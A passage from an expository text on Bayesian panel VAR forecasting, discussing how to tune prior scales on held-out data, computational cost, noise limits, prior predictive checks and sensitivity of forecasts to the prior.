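In Canova and Ciccarelli's results, two models with very different marginal likelihoods forecast output growth about equally well. The log marginal likelihood was −36.90 for the tuned panel VAR and −985.35 for the 21-variable VAR with a Minnesota prior, a gap that would normally settle the choice between them. Yet in the forecasts of 1989 to 1993, the two models' average Theil's U was the same at one quarter and differed by 0.01 at four. This is partly because the marginal likelihood covers the density of all 21 variables, including how well the model describes their noise, whereas Theil's U measures only point forecasts of output growth.

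### Tuning on held-out data

A forecaster who cares about a particular kind of error can tune the prior for it by running a rolling test, like the one on the labour-market panel, for each of several candidate scales. The forecaster then picks the scale with the lowest MSFE, or the one with the highest log predictive score if the width of the forecast distribution also matters. A prior can have a low MSFE and still produce forecast intervals that are too narrow, which only the log predictive score would penalise.

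This takes a lot of computing. With three priors and 128 forecast dates, as in the house-price panel of Pesaran and colleagues, the sampler must run 384 times. Canova and Ciccarelli's hierarchical model needed several hours to produce its forecasts on a computer of the time, while the tuned version needed minutes. In a European Central Bank working paper, ter Steege replaces simulation with an approximation to the posterior, which cuts the time to estimate a panel VAR with an exchangeable prior from possibly several hours to less than a minute. The approximation accurately captured the effects of economic shocks and the overall uncertainty.

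Noise is a harder limit. In the one-coefficient example with 100 units, T = 20 and a noise variance of 1, the inverse-Wishart prior with S = 1 gives an MSFE 0.008 above the best attainable. The difference between the two forecasts' squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.18 for one unit in one period, so it takes about 2,000 independent forecasts for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. A panel of 100 units supplies them in 20 periods, as long as the estimation sample. With 18 countries, it would take more than a century of annual data. It would take longer still for units whose errors move together, such as neighbouring housing markets.

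Distinguishing S = 1 from S = 100 is ten times easier and takes about 200 forecasts, roughly the number Zellner and Hong had with 18 countries and 11 years. Hold-out tests can therefore rule out a badly wrong scale, but they cannot find the best one in a small panel. This is a minor limitation, because a scale within a factor of four of the truth loses almost no forecast accuracy.

When many candidate settings are compared on few forecasts, the best score is partly due to luck, so it overstates how accurate that setting will be on new data. Zellner and Hong's best γ for each country is a clear example, because they identified it from the same forecasts they were scoring. The standard safeguard is to reserve the final periods for testing and leave them out of the choice, but a panel with 20 periods has little room for separate estimation, tuning and test periods.

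The best weight on a unit's own estimate changes with the sample length T. In the example, it rises from 0.17 at T = 10 to 0.29 at T = 20, so a weight tuned on short early samples would pool too much later on. Tuning the variance τ² instead avoids this problem, because τ² describes the units and does not depend on T.

### Checking the prior before seeing the data

A prior predictive check needs no held-out data. The forecaster draws Σ, the common mean and the unit-level coefficients from their priors, computes the forecasts they imply, and asks whether any knowledgeable person would consider those forecasts possible. In 1980, George Box advocated comparing data with a model's prior predictions.

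The house-price priors of Pesaran and colleagues fail this check, which takes about ten minutes by simulation. Their prior covers five coefficients per area and has five degrees of freedom, so each variance equals 5S divided by a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. With S = 1, the median variance is 11, and the median standard deviation of a slope across areas is 3.3. After a quarter in which local prices rose 2 points faster than average, the forecasts for otherwise similar areas would typically differ by more than 6 percentage points. With S = 100, they would differ by 66 points. Both differences are much larger than the typical forecast error in this panel, which is 1.7 points.

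But the prior with S = 1 forecast house prices almost as well as empirical Bayes, because the data from 362 areas largely outweighed it. Failing the check is therefore a reason to look for a better prior, but the forecasts may still be good. Passing it also proves little, because a prior that holds all slopes almost equal produces reasonable-looking forecasts. The check therefore catches scales that are too large much more readily than scales that are too small. It also depends on the forecaster's judgement of what is possible, which may come from having seen the data.

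### Measuring sensitivity from a single run

The simplest way to measure how much a forecast depends on the prior is to change the scale, run the sampler again and compare. A forecaster can also get the effect of a small change from the draws of one run. If S is s times the identity matrix, then

change in the forecast per unit change in log s = −(νs/2) × covariance of θ_i'w and tr(Σ⁻¹)

where the covariance is taken over the posterior draws. This follows from differentiating the posterior mean with respect to the prior's scale. It gives a separate number for each unit and forecast date, so it can identify the areas or quarters in which the prior matters most.

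The measure describes only small changes. For one coefficient with weight λ on the unit's own estimate, a 1 percent increase in τ² raises the weight by λ(1 − λ) percentage points. That is 0.23 points in the worked example with S = 1, where λ is 0.64, but 0.02 points with S = 100, where λ is 0.98. The forecasts are therefore least sensitive to small changes in the prior under the worst of the three priors, because it produces almost no pooling. A forecaster who tried scales of 90 and 110 would see almost no difference and could mistake this for robustness.
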